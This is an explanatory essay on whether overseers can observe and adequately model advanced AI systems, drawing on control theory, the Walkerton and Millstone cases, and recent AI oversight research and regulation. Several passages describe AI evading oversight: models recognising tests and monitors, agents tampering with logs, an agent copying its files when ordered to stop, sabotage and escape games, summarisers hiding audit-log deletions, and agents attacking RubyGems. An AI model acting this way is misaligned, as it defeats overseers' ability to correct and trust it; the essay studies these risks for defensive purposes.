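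Overseers can also combine channels. Suppose monitors of actions, reasoning and internal activity miss 45%, 20% and 50% of bad runs. If their misses are independent, only 4.5% of bad runs get past all three (0.45 × 0.2 × 0.5). If every run that the reasoning monitor misses also gets past the other two, the combined miss rate is 20%, and the other two add nothing. Independence is plausible when a model is careless, but much less plausible when it is trying to avoid detection, because it would misbehave where every monitor is weak.

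Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect lost control has fallen behind AI's capabilities, and that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see. The first claim fits AISI's results. The second goes too far for containment, which can work without anyone observing the agent. For example, an agent on a computer with no network connection cannot reach the internet, whatever it is planning. Someone still has to check that the containment is intact, but that is easier to observe than an agent's plan.

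The case against observability rests on the last row of the table and the trend in the third. A model might recognise tests and monitors, need no written reasoning for a harmful plan, and be able to carry out the plan in a few ordinary-looking steps. Until it acted, its logs, reasoning and test results would be the same as a safe model's. Collecting more of them would not help, just as more readings from the catalyst gauge would not help someone who needs the temperature. Only internal activity could distinguish the two models, and the instruments for measuring it are not yet dependable.

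Nobody has shown that any current model is like this, and the agents that wrote openly about tampering with their logs were not like this. But each ingredient exists to some degree, and the trend is towards more of them. In May 2026, after interviewing 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues concluded in *Loss of Oversight* that much oversight depends on conditions that are likely to erode unless people intervene. By December, AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) found that many of the relevant properties were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

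For now, overseers can observe many of an AI system's actions and much of its reasoning, but they cannot rely on observing its dispositions. They can partly compensate by giving an agent less access, which reduces the harm a bad disposition can cause and leaves them only the limits to monitor. However, an agent that can do less harm can usually also do less of the work its owners want from it, a tradeoff Leveson described for nuclear weapons.

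## Can people hold an adequate model of an advanced AI system?

An overseer who gives an agent less access still needs some model of the agent to know which limits are enough. Leveson asks only that a model be complete enough that using it never leads to a violated safety constraint. For an AI system, an adequate model lets an overseer predict, well enough to keep a given constraint, how the system will act in new situations and respond to intervention.

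How much the overseer's model must contain depends on the constraint. Suppose an agent must not contact outside computers, and all its traffic passes through a filter. The overseer needs a good model of the filter and of any way around it, but doesn't need to know much about the agent's reasoning. Now suppose the agent must not sabotage the code it writes. No filter separates sabotage from ordinary work, so the overseer has to predict when the agent would attempt sabotage.

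A record of an AI system's ordinary work is not enough to predict how it will respond to an intervention. Two agents could behave identically until somebody orders them to stop, at which point one stops and the other first copies its files to another machine. Their earlier records would support the same prediction about both, and it would be wrong for one of them.

An adequate model also differs from a full account of how the system works. A company that has an AI system's weights already has a full account in one sense, because it can run the system on any input and see the output. But the company lacks a shorter description that holds for inputs nobody has tried. The invented reactor's equation is such a description, because it predicts the temperature without describing the molecules.

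### Requisite variety and the weaker overseer

Some writers argue that people cannot hold an adequate model of a system more capable than they are. One argument starts from Ashby's law of requisite variety, by which a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, applies the law to the people who supervise the agents. It argues that unaided human oversight fails for mathematical rather than managerial reasons, because the variety of the agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with their number, tools and autonomy, while a person's cognitive variety stays fixed.

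An agent that issues 20 commands, each chosen from 1,000 options, can produce 10<sup>60</sup> different sequences (about 199 bits of variety), so no person could prepare a separate response to each.

But this use of the law omits the extra term Ashby included for responses that give the same outcome for many disturbances. Blocking a connection is one such response, because the outcome is "no contact" whatever the agent was trying to send. If the constraint is only about outside contact, one response can deal with all 10<sup>60</sup> sequences.

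The argument works better against overseers who let the agent act and repair the damage afterwards. A deleted database and a leaked password need different repairs, so the overseer's range of repairs has to grow with the agent's range of actions.

The law of requisite variety also concerns the number of possibilities, not how hard they are to tell apart. Whether a program contains a back door is a single bit of information, but an expert may need a week to find out. An overseer less capable than the system usually has enough responses (allow, block, ask somebody else) but lacks the ability to pick the right one. This is a serious problem, but the law does not show that it is insoluble.

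*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) keeps the requirement but limits it. An overseer has to cover only the behaviour that the system actually exhibits, measured as log₂(1 + MS), where M is the scale of the task space and S, between 0 and 1, is how much of it the system can cover. With a million tasks, the requirement never exceeds about 20 bits, and it rises by only one bit when the system goes from covering half the tasks to covering all of them.

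The same paper addresses an apparent counterexample from experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained on labels from a weaker one can end up better than its supervisor. The paper classes this as teaching, not guarding, because the weak model only supplies a training signal and does not have to cover everything the strong one might do. That seems right, because the strong model's better performance does not show that the weak one could catch it cheating.

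### The halting problem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues from computability theory. The paper calls a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops the machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and always correctly determines whether program R will harm humans when given data D.

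The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church had shown that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. For any program T and input I, we can build a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something that harms humans. The new program does harm exactly when T stops on I. If Harm always gave the right answer, it would determine whether T stops, for every T and I. Since no procedure can do that, Harm cannot exist.

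The proof is valid. It also applies to a single fixed machine if that machine can run any program somebody gives it, which Alfonseca and colleagues assume a superintelligence could. But an ordinary laptop can do this too, apart from its limited memory. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove opening an application on a phone won't set off a nuclear war, and that people use phones anyway because they are confident enough for practical purposes. They doubt people could be as confident about a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it comes from what a superintelligence might do, and the theorem doesn't strengthen it.

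The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but an overseer does not need one that accurate. A cautious checker could allow only the programs it can prove harmless within an hour. It would block some harmless programs but never allow a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment excludes this checker because it requires the strategy to let every harmless program run, which a safety constraint does not require.

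An overseer can also ask only about a limited number of steps. If a program's input is known, whether it will attempt something harmful in its first million steps is decidable, because someone can run it in isolation for that long and check. An overseer doesn't always have to predict harm, either. In the proof, harm is a single labelled operation, so a monitor could let the program run and block that operation. Real harm has no label, which makes such a monitor much harder to build, but that difficulty comes from having to recognise harm and has little to do with halting.

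Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the problem with busy beavers, which are programs that write as many symbols as any program of their size can before stopping. No procedure can identify them at every size. When the paper appeared, nobody knew whether the best known program with five states was a busy beaver, because researchers had failed to analyze about 40 others. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that it was. The general problem is still undecidable, but people have settled it for every program with five states.

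Alfonseca and colleagues reject the idea of restricting the programs. They write that formal verification, which proves that a program has a desired property, works only for highly restricted programs and could not cope with a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change and takes the state of the world as its input. Their objection is about the usefulness of restricted programs, and it leaves open whether people could get much of the benefit from systems with narrower tasks.

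They close by claiming that mathematics limits anyone's ability to guarantee zero risk of catastrophe. But engineers seldom require zero risk. The United States, for example, requires nuclear reactors to have a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per year (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*).

### Predicting a smarter system

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than people, even if they know its final goals. The paper's proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person.

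The middle step is weak. Someone running an exact copy of a chess program can find out its next move without being good at chess. An overseer with a copy of an AI model can do the same for any one situation, as long as the copy gets the same input and random numbers. Some decisions are also easy to predict without help. For example, a beginner can often tell that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen. The argument supports only a weaker claim, that unaided people cannot predict all of a smarter system's decisions in advance.

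Yampolskiy accepts that people can make statistical predictions that beat chance, and that they can often predict outcomes when they cannot predict actions. For example, the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know what move it would make next, but they knew it would play to win. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on physical processes whose details nobody can predict without a full simulation, but whose large-scale behaviour follows simpler rules. He concludes that completely safe AI is impossible, but that AI can be made safer.

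Safety constraints often concern the means a system uses, so predicting the outcome may not show whether the system will satisfy them. Yampolskiy notes that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and that most of them are unsafe. Someone who correctly predicts that Deep Blue will win still cannot say whether it will sacrifice its queen on the way, so the prediction would not help check a constraint to keep the queen.

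Yampolskiy also discusses strong cognitive uncontainability, a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. It describes an agent that knows facts people don't and can use them to win in ways people would not recognise in advance. This is a better argument against coarse models than the proof is. An overseer might model every route by which an agent could send data over a network, and the agent might send data through something no one had thought of as a network. A coarse model could still be adequate if it included that route, but the overseer would not know to include it. Such omissions become more likely as the gap in knowledge grows.

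### Leaving out detail

These arguments rule out a complete or infallible model, but not a coarse one that is good enough for one constraint. The last argument does give a reason to doubt that people will pick the right variables. A model can safely ignore the difference between two cases if both call for the same response, just as the caretaker of the hall could write the same note for two evenings that led to the same decision.

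Suppose overseers will tolerate an agent damaging a live service in at most one coding task in 10,000. In tests it does so in one task in 100,000, so a model of the agent that treats all coding tasks as safe looks adequate. But the agent does damage only when it has access to the live service. It had access in 1% of the tests, and it did damage in one in 1,000 of those. If it has access in half of its real tasks, it will do damage in one task in 2,000, fifty times as often as in the tests.

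The overseers' model needed one more distinction, between tasks with and without access, but not a theory of how the agent thinks. If they had looked for this distinction by sampling tasks at random, they would have needed about 100,000 tests to expect a single failure. About 1,000 would have been enough if they had guessed that access might matter and tested tasks with access separately.

### Restricting the system until a simple model fits

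Overseers can also change the system to fit their model. The catalyst limit did this for the invented reactor's cooling switch. In the coding example, removing the agent's access to the live service would make "coding tasks are safe" true.

*The CASE Framework* recommends restrictions of this kind and tools that help people handle more. For each team of people and agents, a company would calculate the agents' peak variety and refuse to deploy them until oversight could match it. The peak matters because reviewers who can handle 100 alarms an hour will cope with an average of 50 but not with 400 in one hour. Each team would oversee its own agents within limits set by the company, so that oversight did not all go through one central office.

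The framework's comparison of a shortfall in oversight to a structure that cannot carry its load makes the method seem more precise than it is. Engineers can measure a load in tonnes, but there is no agreed way to measure how much of an agent's behaviour needs regulating.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) questions whether people need to control the AI. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people could stay in control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without directly controlling AI systems. For example, if warehouse staff can work from paper records, they can send out food whatever the ordering software does, so their manager needs a model of the warehouse more than a model of the software. The definition also makes control easier to lose, since AI well below superintelligence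 could disrupt the food supply without trying to take control of anything.

If overseers restrict an AI system, they need to model whatever restrains it instead of the system itself. They can be wrong about the restraints too, and a capable agent has more ways to discover their mistakes than they do.

### Checking the product

Overseers can sometimes check what the system produces without understanding the system. For example, anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 without knowing how someone found the two factors or whether that person is honest.

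In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem applied this idea to 123 open-source software libraries. Formal verification had historically taken years of expert effort, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks. They run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). They cover 239 entry points where test programs feed data into a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and show that the compiled program will exit normally for any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

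People don't need to read Claude's 180 million lines of proof, which nobody could do, because the core of a proof checker called Rocq tested the proofs against the stated properties. If that core is sound, a proof it accepts is valid whether or not the author is honest. A single proof covers all the inputs, which have about 500 million bits of variety.

The work also answers part of Alfonseca and colleagues' case. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will crash, but Claude looked for proofs about particular programs. It patched bugs it found along the way and failed on some targets, for which Anthropic is publishing only the specifications. People can still verify only a restricted class of programs, but that class now includes a good deal of ordinary software.

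The proofs depend on a model of the computer in which a program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. They also don't rule out other bugs, because a library can return a wrong answer without crashing. The overseer no longer needs a model of Claude but does need to know what the proofs assume and prove.

A proof checker cannot determine whether the proved statement is the one people wanted. This is easy to settle for a famous theorem. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic reports that a separate program confirmed that the statement Claude proved matched the one in Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics. Most software has no agreed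 statement that could be used for such a comparison.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a proof can fall short of what people want. The researchers reproduced a published method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of simple coding problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% contained no statement of what the result should be, and only 1.9% tied such a statement to a separate specification. The method's own example left such statements out, so the results partly reflect the instructions, and a statement can be meaningful without a separate specification. Even so, anyone who heard only that 99.1% of the programs were "verified" would badly overestimate what the proofs covered.

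Even when a proof refers to a specification, the specification may not capture what the program should do. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, with a specification that requires only a result of zero or more. A program that always returns 0 passes, although the right answer for 5, 3 and 7 is 7. Their own system required every proof to refer to a specification, yet about 11% and 15% of the verified programs on two benchmarks failed hidden tests. Expert review does not reliably catch bad specifications. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited a benchmark for verified code and found arguably erroneous specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's authors had accepted.

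Checking a product therefore requires an exact statement of what the product should do, instead of a model of its maker. This works well for a program that sorts a list, but it can't be used for an agent that negotiates contracts or runs a laboratory, because nobody can formally state everything such an agent must not do, and many of its actions take effect before anybody can check them.

### Help from other AI systems

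Where proof is not possible, overseers can get help from other AI systems. Ashby's last chapter on regulation is about amplifying it, and building a thermostat is a simple example. An AI monitor that reads a million logs for one person also amplifies regulation, but nobody understands such a monitor as completely as a builder can understand a thermostat.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported an encouraging early experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on test tasks than the assistant alone or people without it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several more elaborate methods. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge.

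Engels and colleagues measured how oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which a Guard tries to keep control and a Houdini tries to evade it.

| Game | The Guard's task | Whose play improves more with general ability | Guard's success when 400 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find and vote out the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Guard | 13.5% |
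| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side after three rounds of argument | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a program in which the Houdini has hidden a fault | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping a fictional company over five simulated months | Guard | 9.4% |

The points are Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If the Guard's rating is E<sub>G</sub> and the Houdini's is E<sub>H</sub>, the Guard wins with probability

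1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

A Guard rated 400 points below Houdini in the game itself therefore wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues rated each model separately as Guard and as Houdini in each game, then compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In their theory, skill at a game rises in a straight line with general ability, except that very weak models cannot play at all and very strong ones cannot improve further. The 400-point gap in the table is in general ability, and the success rates come from the fitted lines.

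The rates are low. Even Debate's 51.7% is hardly better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. The slopes are more hopeful because, in three of the four games, greater general ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini. A Guard that kept pace with the Houdini would therefore do better as both improved.

In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their altered programs worked. Among the back doors that worked, theirs were no harder to spot. The back doors were also often obvious to people. A proof that a program gives the specified output for every input would rule out such a back door however strong the Houdini was, so checking the product could replace a Guard here.

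Oversight can also go in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose that the last model is 400 points stronger than the first, that the Guard would win ten times in 11 against a Houdini of equal ability, and that ability helps both roles equally. The formula then gives the following results.

| Number of steps | Gap in ability at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
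|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |

Adding steps makes each step safer by narrowing the gap, but every step has to succeed, so two steps are best. Extra steps help only when the overseer's task is easier than the evader's. If the game gave the Guard no advantage at equal ability, the chance of success would fall from 9% with one step to 6% with two. The rates Engels and colleagues report for their own games already assume the best number of steps.

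These are simple games, and the Houdinis misbehaved because their prompts told them to. The models are also old, but METR's more recent monitoring tests suggest the same conclusion. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead combines methods for making agents act cautiously with conformal prediction to obtain formal guarantees for systems in use. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that uses past cases to set an error rate in advance. In its basic form, it assumes that new cases resemble the past ones.

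### A process that keeps changing

Conant and Ashby recognised that when a regulated system changes, the regulator's model has to change with it. AI systems change when their developers retrain them, or when they gain new tools, keep notes from earlier work or start working with other agents. Findings about one version may not hold for the next. AISI's sabotage tests, for example, gave different results for different Claude models, so an overseer who judged one model by another's results could have been wrong.

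If thorough testing takes three months and the developer replaces the system every two months, overseers never have an up-to-date model of the system in use. They can test faster or ask the developer to replace the system less often. They can also rely on the parts of their model that last. Their knowledge of a network filter stays accurate as long as the new system cannot get around it. A proof remains valid for the exact program it describes, but the next version needs a new proof. Predictions about the system's dispositions are the most likely to go out of date, and constraints on sabotage and deception depend on those predictions.

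Barrett and colleagues exclude AI systems that modify their own training from their analysis. They also leave open whether their STAMP framework can apply to artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, since there can be no evidence yet. A system that redesigned itself would change partly through its own choices, and perhaps faster than people could revise their model of it.

The risk from frequent changes accumulates even when each change is fairly safe. Engels and colleagues calculate how long control would last if every round of oversight carried the same chance of losing it permanently. With a 1% chance per round, the probability of still being in control falls to one half after 69 rounds, which take less than six years at one round a month and eleven and a half years at one every two months. Holding rounds less often would therefore probably make control last longer, even if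 nobody improved the tests.

### What a summary describes

People who rely on an AI's summaries may form a model of the summaries rather than of the system they oversee. The generic company that Carlucci and colleagues analysed depends partly on such summaries. If the summariser wrote "routine maintenance" both when an agent did maintenance and when it deleted audit logs, an overseer could learn to predict the summaries perfectly and know nothing about the deletions.

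Such an overseer has a model of the agent and the summariser combined. That model is adequate only if the summaries preserve the distinctions the constraint depends on, so the overseer also needs to know what the summariser tends to leave out. This may be easier to learn than the agent's behaviour because the summariser has a narrower task.

Randomly checking raw logs is an inefficient way to learn how often the summariser omits violations. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a violation and the summariser omits 5% of violations. Overseers who read the raw logs of 1,000 runs would expect to find one violation, which the summariser would probably have reported. If they instead planted 200 violations, they would expect to find ten omissions. But planted violations cover only the kinds that somebody thought of, and a capable summariser might recognise them as a test.

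Accuracy in tests is not enough if the summariser has a reason to protect the agent. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* requires an overseer to be able to tell cases apart, act in time and act against the interest of the system it oversees. The paper calls this last requirement independence and, citing an article about auditors, holds that it can rest only on institutional structure, not on professional ethics. This suggests using a summariser from a different developer and keeping the raw logs open to people, so that they can check the source directly, as the officers did in 1980 when they contacted the radars.

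## Can companies and governments meet the two conditions?

Most of the people responsible for an AI system never open its logs. A company director or a minister learns about it from written reports, audits, tests and staff who speak up. This information passes through several people, arrives late and omits whatever somebody thought unimportant. An institution's model of the system is also scattered across rules, files and the heads of people who may never meet. To meet the two conditions, the institution has to get the right facts to somebody who understands them while that person can still act.

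It also has to observe the organisation that runs the system. Wahlström and Rollenhagen suggest describing an organisation's state by its values, goals and structure. They regard a large gap between how the organisation is described on paper and how it really works as a possible unsafe state, and expect audits and reviews to be able to detect it. In one Canadian town, such a gap lasted more than 20 years.

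### The water supply at Walkerton

In May 2000, bacteria got into the drinking water of Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people in Ontario. Seven people died and more than 2,300 became ill. The Walkerton Inquiry found that most or all of the contamination came from manure on a farm near Well 5, a shallow well, after five days of heavy rain.

Every day, the operators were supposed to measure the chlorine left in the treated water. If contamination uses up all the chlorine, the reading falls to zero, which warns the operators. On most days they skipped the measurement and recorded an invented number.

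| May 2000 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | Bacteria enter the system, then or soon afterwards |
| 13 to 15 | Workers check Well 5 without measuring the chlorine |
| 17 | A private laboratory reports *E. coli* to the town's utility, and to nobody else |
| 19 | The local health unit asks about the water, and the utility's manager says it is "okay" |
| 21 | The health unit, still without the results, advises residents to boil their water |
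| 23 | The health unit learns of the laboratory's results |

The laboratory had no legal duty to tell anybody except its client. Until 1996, provincial government laboratories did most of this testing and shared the results with the authorities. The province then ended the service to save money, and most towns hired private laboratories. A guideline still called for laboratories to notify the environment ministry, but Walkerton's new laboratory did not know about it. According to the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Failure to Enact a Notification Regulation*, some other laboratories knew about the guideline but decided not to follow it, because they thought only a law could override their clients' confidentiality.

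Ontario already had such a law for medical laboratories. A laboratory that found a reportable disease in a patient's sample had to tell the local medical officer within 24 hours, but a laboratory that found the cause of that disease in the town's water had no duty to tell the officer. In 1997 the health minister asked the environment minister to close this gap. The environment minister declined, and the province introduced the duty only after the outbreak.

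The ministry still received some feedback. Leveson reports that between January and April 2000, Walkerton's laboratory notified the ministry five times of bacteria that suggested surface water was entering the supply. Ministry staff phoned the utility, accepted its assurances and did not tell the medical officer. A 1998 inspection had also found *E. coli* in treated water and too little chlorine. The health inspector filed the inspection report, assuming the ministry would follow it up. The mayor assumed the utility would, and the utility's commissioners took the manager's word. The ministry never scheduled another inspection.

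Leveson links this to cuts at the ministry, writing that its budget fell by 42% and that it laid off 900 of the 2,400 staff responsible for monitoring, testing, inspection and enforcement. The Walkerton Inquiry's *The Ministry of the Environment Budget Reductions* reports that the ministry's annual estimates fell by more than 44% in five years and that its funded posts of every kind fell from 2,430 to 1,529 in four years. Leveson's 900 therefore probably covers the whole ministry. The starting figure of 2,430 includes energy staff who were part of the ministry only for a time.

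The local office's workload is better evidence of observability than either total. Its staff numbers hardly changed, but the share of staff time spent on municipal water fell by half. By 1999–2000, staff could spend an average of 7.7 hours a year on each of 54 water systems. They inspected ten systems a year, so inspecting all of them would take more than five years. The inquiry found that the cuts made the ministry less likely to follow up the 1998 inspection, but it was not certain that the ministry would have done so without them.

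The ministry's model of the water supply was poor as well. Several officers in the local office did not know that *E. coli* could kill. The ministry's files recorded that Well 5 was vulnerable to surface water, but nobody told the inspectors to check those files or the utility's daily records. The inquiry thought the daily records would have exposed the false readings.

The inquiry estimated that a legal duty to report would have led to a warning by 19 May and prevented 300 to 400 illnesses, though probably no deaths. Continuous monitors for chlorine and cloudiness at Well 5 would have prevented the outbreak. The contamination spread faster than any control loop running through a laboratory, a ministry and a health unit could respond, so only a controller at the well could have stopped it.

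### Complaints at Millstone

At the Millstone nuclear power station in Connecticut, the authorities had plenty of reports and had to decide which to believe. *Striving for safety* (Flach, Carroll and colleagues, 2015) describes how pressure to cut costs led to a growing maintenance backlog and many complaints from workers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received about 50 allegations a year from employees. It stepped in firmly only in 1996, when *Time* magazine was preparing a story about the harassment of workers who raised safety concerns. It then required proof that all three reactors complied with the rules before they could restart.

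Flach and colleagues treat this as a problem of signal detection. A manager who investigates every complaint wastes money, and one who ignores most of them will miss a real fault. A sensible rule is similar to the one for the caretaker deciding whether to heat the hall. If an investigation costs $20,000 and ignoring a real fault would cost $10 million, any complaint with more than a 0.2% chance of being right is worth investigating. Most investigations would then find nothing. A manager who distrusts the staff will underestimate the chance that a complaint is right, and the low rate of confirmed complaints will seem to justify the distrust.

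Managers at Millstone also affected how well they could observe problems. Under a new leader who was trying to improve safety, the company disciplined the manager of its oversight department over old failings. Many employees took this as an attack on independent oversight. Workers who expect punishment may stop reporting problems or take them to the regulator instead. Penalising an AI model for what it writes in its reasoning has a similar effect, because it changes the written reasoning used to monitor the model as well as the model's behaviour.

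Some faults are too rare for anyone to recognise at a single site. Flach and colleagues discuss slips in American fast-food restaurants, where workers had about four falls per 100 full-time jobs over two years. A restaurant with 20 full-time jobs would average less than one fall, and the manager could easily blame it on carelessness. Researchers who studied 36 restaurants found that most used a floor cleaner that works only in cold water, and that 62% of the employees who used it mixed it with warm or hot water. AI incidents may be similar. A company could mistake an odd event for a glitch, and only somebody who received reports of the same event from several companies could see the pattern.

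### What AI companies disclose

Developers of the most advanced AI now have some of the duties that Ontario's laboratories lacked.

| Body | What it receives | Must companies provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Published safety frameworks, regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, reports of critical incidents | Yes |
| European Union | Evaluations of systemic risk, reports of serious incidents | Yes |
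| European Union | Access to Anthropic's Mythos model | No, by agreement |
| US federal government | Early access to some models | No, under a voluntary framework |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Models to test, sometimes before release | No, by agreement |

California's law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The time runs from when the developer discovers the incident, which is a weakness because a company with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report. Discovery can also take months, as it did when outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems.

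The summaries of catastrophic risk are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents did not name anybody responsible for producing them or the risk assessments behind them. Even if such people exist inside the companies, outsiders can check that a company has published a framework but not that anybody is following it. At Walkerton, too, the public could read the guidelines but could not see what was done in practice.

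When access to a model depends on agreement, government bodies get it at different times. Anthropic launched Mythos in April 2026, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed its agreement for access on 1 June. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and with its safeguards turned off, which required the developer's cooperation.

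### Access before release

The U.S. government's feedback from AI developers shrank in 2025 and partly returned in 2026. President Biden's 2023 order on AI imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. In June 2026, Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government early access to their most powerful models. Nothing in the order may be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. The White House called oversight of AI models government overreach and said it was not conducting any, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

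Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the access lasts up to 30 days before release to "trusted partners", a group that the developer and the government choose together. News reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release, but the law firms' summaries are more exact. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that gave one day of access would be within the limit.

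Google released four models in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. If the government tested every one for the full 30 days, it would be testing two or three Google models at any time, as well as other companies' models. Reviewers would need enough staff to work on several models at once, but they would still have the full time for each one if companies handed them over early enough. At the same pace, a quarterly summary to California would cover about seven new Google models.

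What the government looks for in a model matters as much as how long it has to look. Taft describes a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities, and Pillsbury, another law firm, says the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count. Selecting models by their cyber capabilities makes sense if the main worry is that criminals will use them to break into computers. But a model with modest hacking skills could still sabotage its owner's code.

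Outsiders cannot examine the process. The administration completed the framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered or who was allowed to see it, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*. Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, since a developer who knows the questions can train a model to answer them. Keeping the basic rules secret is harder to justify, because companies need to know what information to provide and the public needs to know whether anybody is receiving it.

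The government has substantial power to act despite these limits on its information. Conner reports that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. But a regulator that can stop a product without being able to observe it well may stop the wrong product or act too late.

### Systems in use inside the company

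Giving outside testers access before release can also be too late, because companies use their models internally first. An agent that writes its developer's code can do harm before any outside tester has seen it. California's summaries cover this period, but they come months apart.

A company's own monitoring is faster but can still lag behind the work. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe checking agents' sessions after the sessions end. A reviewer may therefore approve a change before the monitor's warning about it arrives. The reviewer also reads the agent's explanation with the code, and may check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

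Carlucci and colleagues also consider how good safeguards might weaken without any single failure. Staff might grant exceptions to the access rules and delete alerts that have never caught anything, while agents produce more code for the same number of reviewers. Each decision would be reasonable, but together they would loosen every control. A new model can also create a gap suddenly if the monitors were set up for the old one. The analysis relies on public documents, so it identifies ways this could happen but does not show that it has.

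A published framework would look the same before and after such a decline. Carlucci and colleagues therefore want companies to report figures that change, such as the share of agent activity they monitor, the time from an alert to a response, the volume of agents' code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions. Since some of these figures would help an attacker, they suggest publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence. This looks like the most useful single improvement to outside observability. A well-run company should already have these numbers, and outsiders would not have to rely on assurances alone, as the ministry did in its phone calls to the utility.

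Even good figures reach a regulator too late for an emergency. Flach and colleagues argue that where feedback is slow, higher levels should change policy in small steps, and people with direct information should have the authority to respond quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but somebody still has to give that order. In the public documents they studied, Carlucci and colleagues found someone with authority to expand an AI system's use before an audit, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it.

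### Perplexity as a sensor

A regulator might prefer one number to compare across companies. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity. A lower perplexity means better text prediction, so each limit would set the minimum perplexity a model may have.

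Perplexity is attractive as a sensor because it is easy to measure and can be measured long before a model reaches the public. However, companies would have to agree on how to calculate it, because each company divides text differently into tokens, the pieces that a model reads. Suppose a model gives a passage a probability of 1 in 2<sup>60</sup>. If the passage has 20 tokens, the perplexity is 2<sup>60/20</sup> = 8. If it has 30, the perplexity is 2<sup>60/30</sup> = 4, although the prediction is equally good. Measuring uncertainty per character would remove this difference.

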